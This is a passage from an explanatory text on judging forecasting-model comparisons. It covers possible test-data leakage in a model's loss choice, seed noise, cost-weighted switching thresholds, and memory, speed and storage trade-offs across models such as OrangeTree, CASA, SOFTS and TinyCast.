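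**Whether test data influenced the design.** OrangeTree minimizes a mixture of absolute and squared error during training, and the paper compares six mixtures at a horizon of 96 steps. This comparison appears to use test data, because the chosen mixture's scores equal the final test scores on all three datasets. The researchers may have chosen the mixture on validation data and included the comparison only to illustrate that choice. If they chose it from these scores, the final results are slightly too good. The effect would be negligible on ETTh1, where the three best mixtures scored between 0.368 and 0.370. The gap is wider on the weather dataset, where the chosen mixture scored 0.149 and the others between 0.154 and 0.158.

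The evidence therefore doesn't establish that OrangeTree ranks first on ETTh1, though it doesn't show that OrangeTree and CASA are equally good either. OrangeTree's lead on ETTm1 is much better supported. It averaged 0.366 ± 0.001 over five seeds, 0.011 below TQNet, and retraining noise of that size could not explain the gap.

### Deciding whether a real difference matters

Even when a gap between models is real, its importance depends on how much harm the errors do. In the example, A has the lower total error, so it is the better model if a unit of error does the same harm everywhere. Suppose a unit does k times as much harm in the three smaller regions as in the North, perhaps because they have less spare capacity. The total harm is then 80 + 31.5k for A and 90 + 28k for B, so B is better once k exceeds about 2.9. The direction of an error can matter too. Preparing too few hospital beds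 usually does more harm than preparing too many, but absolute error treats the two mistakes alike.

Costs also determine the smallest difference in error worth acting on, which the user should set before seeing any results. Suppose the electricity company that serves the four regions weights them equally and calculates that replacing model A pays off only if the mean relative error falls by at least 0.02. The company then compares the whole interval with that threshold.

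| Candidate to replace A | Gap | 95% interval over runs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 0.050 | 0.038 to 0.062 | Switch |
| Model C | 0.005 | −0.0065 to 0.0165 | Keep A |

The five runs can't show whether C is better than A at all, but they do show that any improvement on these regions and dates is too small to justify switching. If an interval includes the threshold, as B's interval over regions does, the user needs more data. A threshold in the units of the error is easier to relate to costs than a standardized effect size. On the Alipay data, CrossFormer's error was 11% lower than Chronos-2's, but the standardized effect size made the difference look negligible.

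The same calculation should include running costs. Using A in the North and B elsewhere would lower the total error from 111.5 to 108, which is worthwhile only if 3.5 units of error cost more than maintaining a second model. In OrangeTree, a single network trained for all four horizons had the same average error on ETTh1 (0.428) as four separate networks, so using one network could save money without raising that error.

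When two models are about equally accurate, memory use and speed can be reasons to choose one over the other. Lee and colleagues measured both on data from 862 road sensors.

| Model | Mean squared error | Memory (MB) | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFTS | 0.409 | 1,720 | 0.042 |
| CASA | 0.421 | 1,684 | 0.050 |
| iTransformer | 0.428 | 10,360 | 0.162 |
| PatchTST | 0.454 | 21,346 | 0.441 |

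The errors were measured on shorter inputs than memory and speed were, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Still, CASA needed about a sixth of iTransformer's memory, so a user choosing between those two would hardly need to know whether the 0.007 difference in error is noise. SOFTS had the lowest error and was the fastest, and it used 2% more memory than CASA.

On small devices, limited storage can rule out the most accurate model. Reverso's error is 8% lower than TinyCast's, but it has 2.6 million parameters, compared with about 147,000 for TinyCast. The device used to test TinyCast has 2 MiB of permanent storage, too little for Reverso's weights even at one byte each. TinyCast also loses accuracy on the device, because it runs there with low-precision arithmetic and without two steps that improve the forecasts. Its error relative to the seasonal baseline rises from 0.774 to 0.833,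 and the higher figure is the relevant one for anyone planning to run it on such a device.
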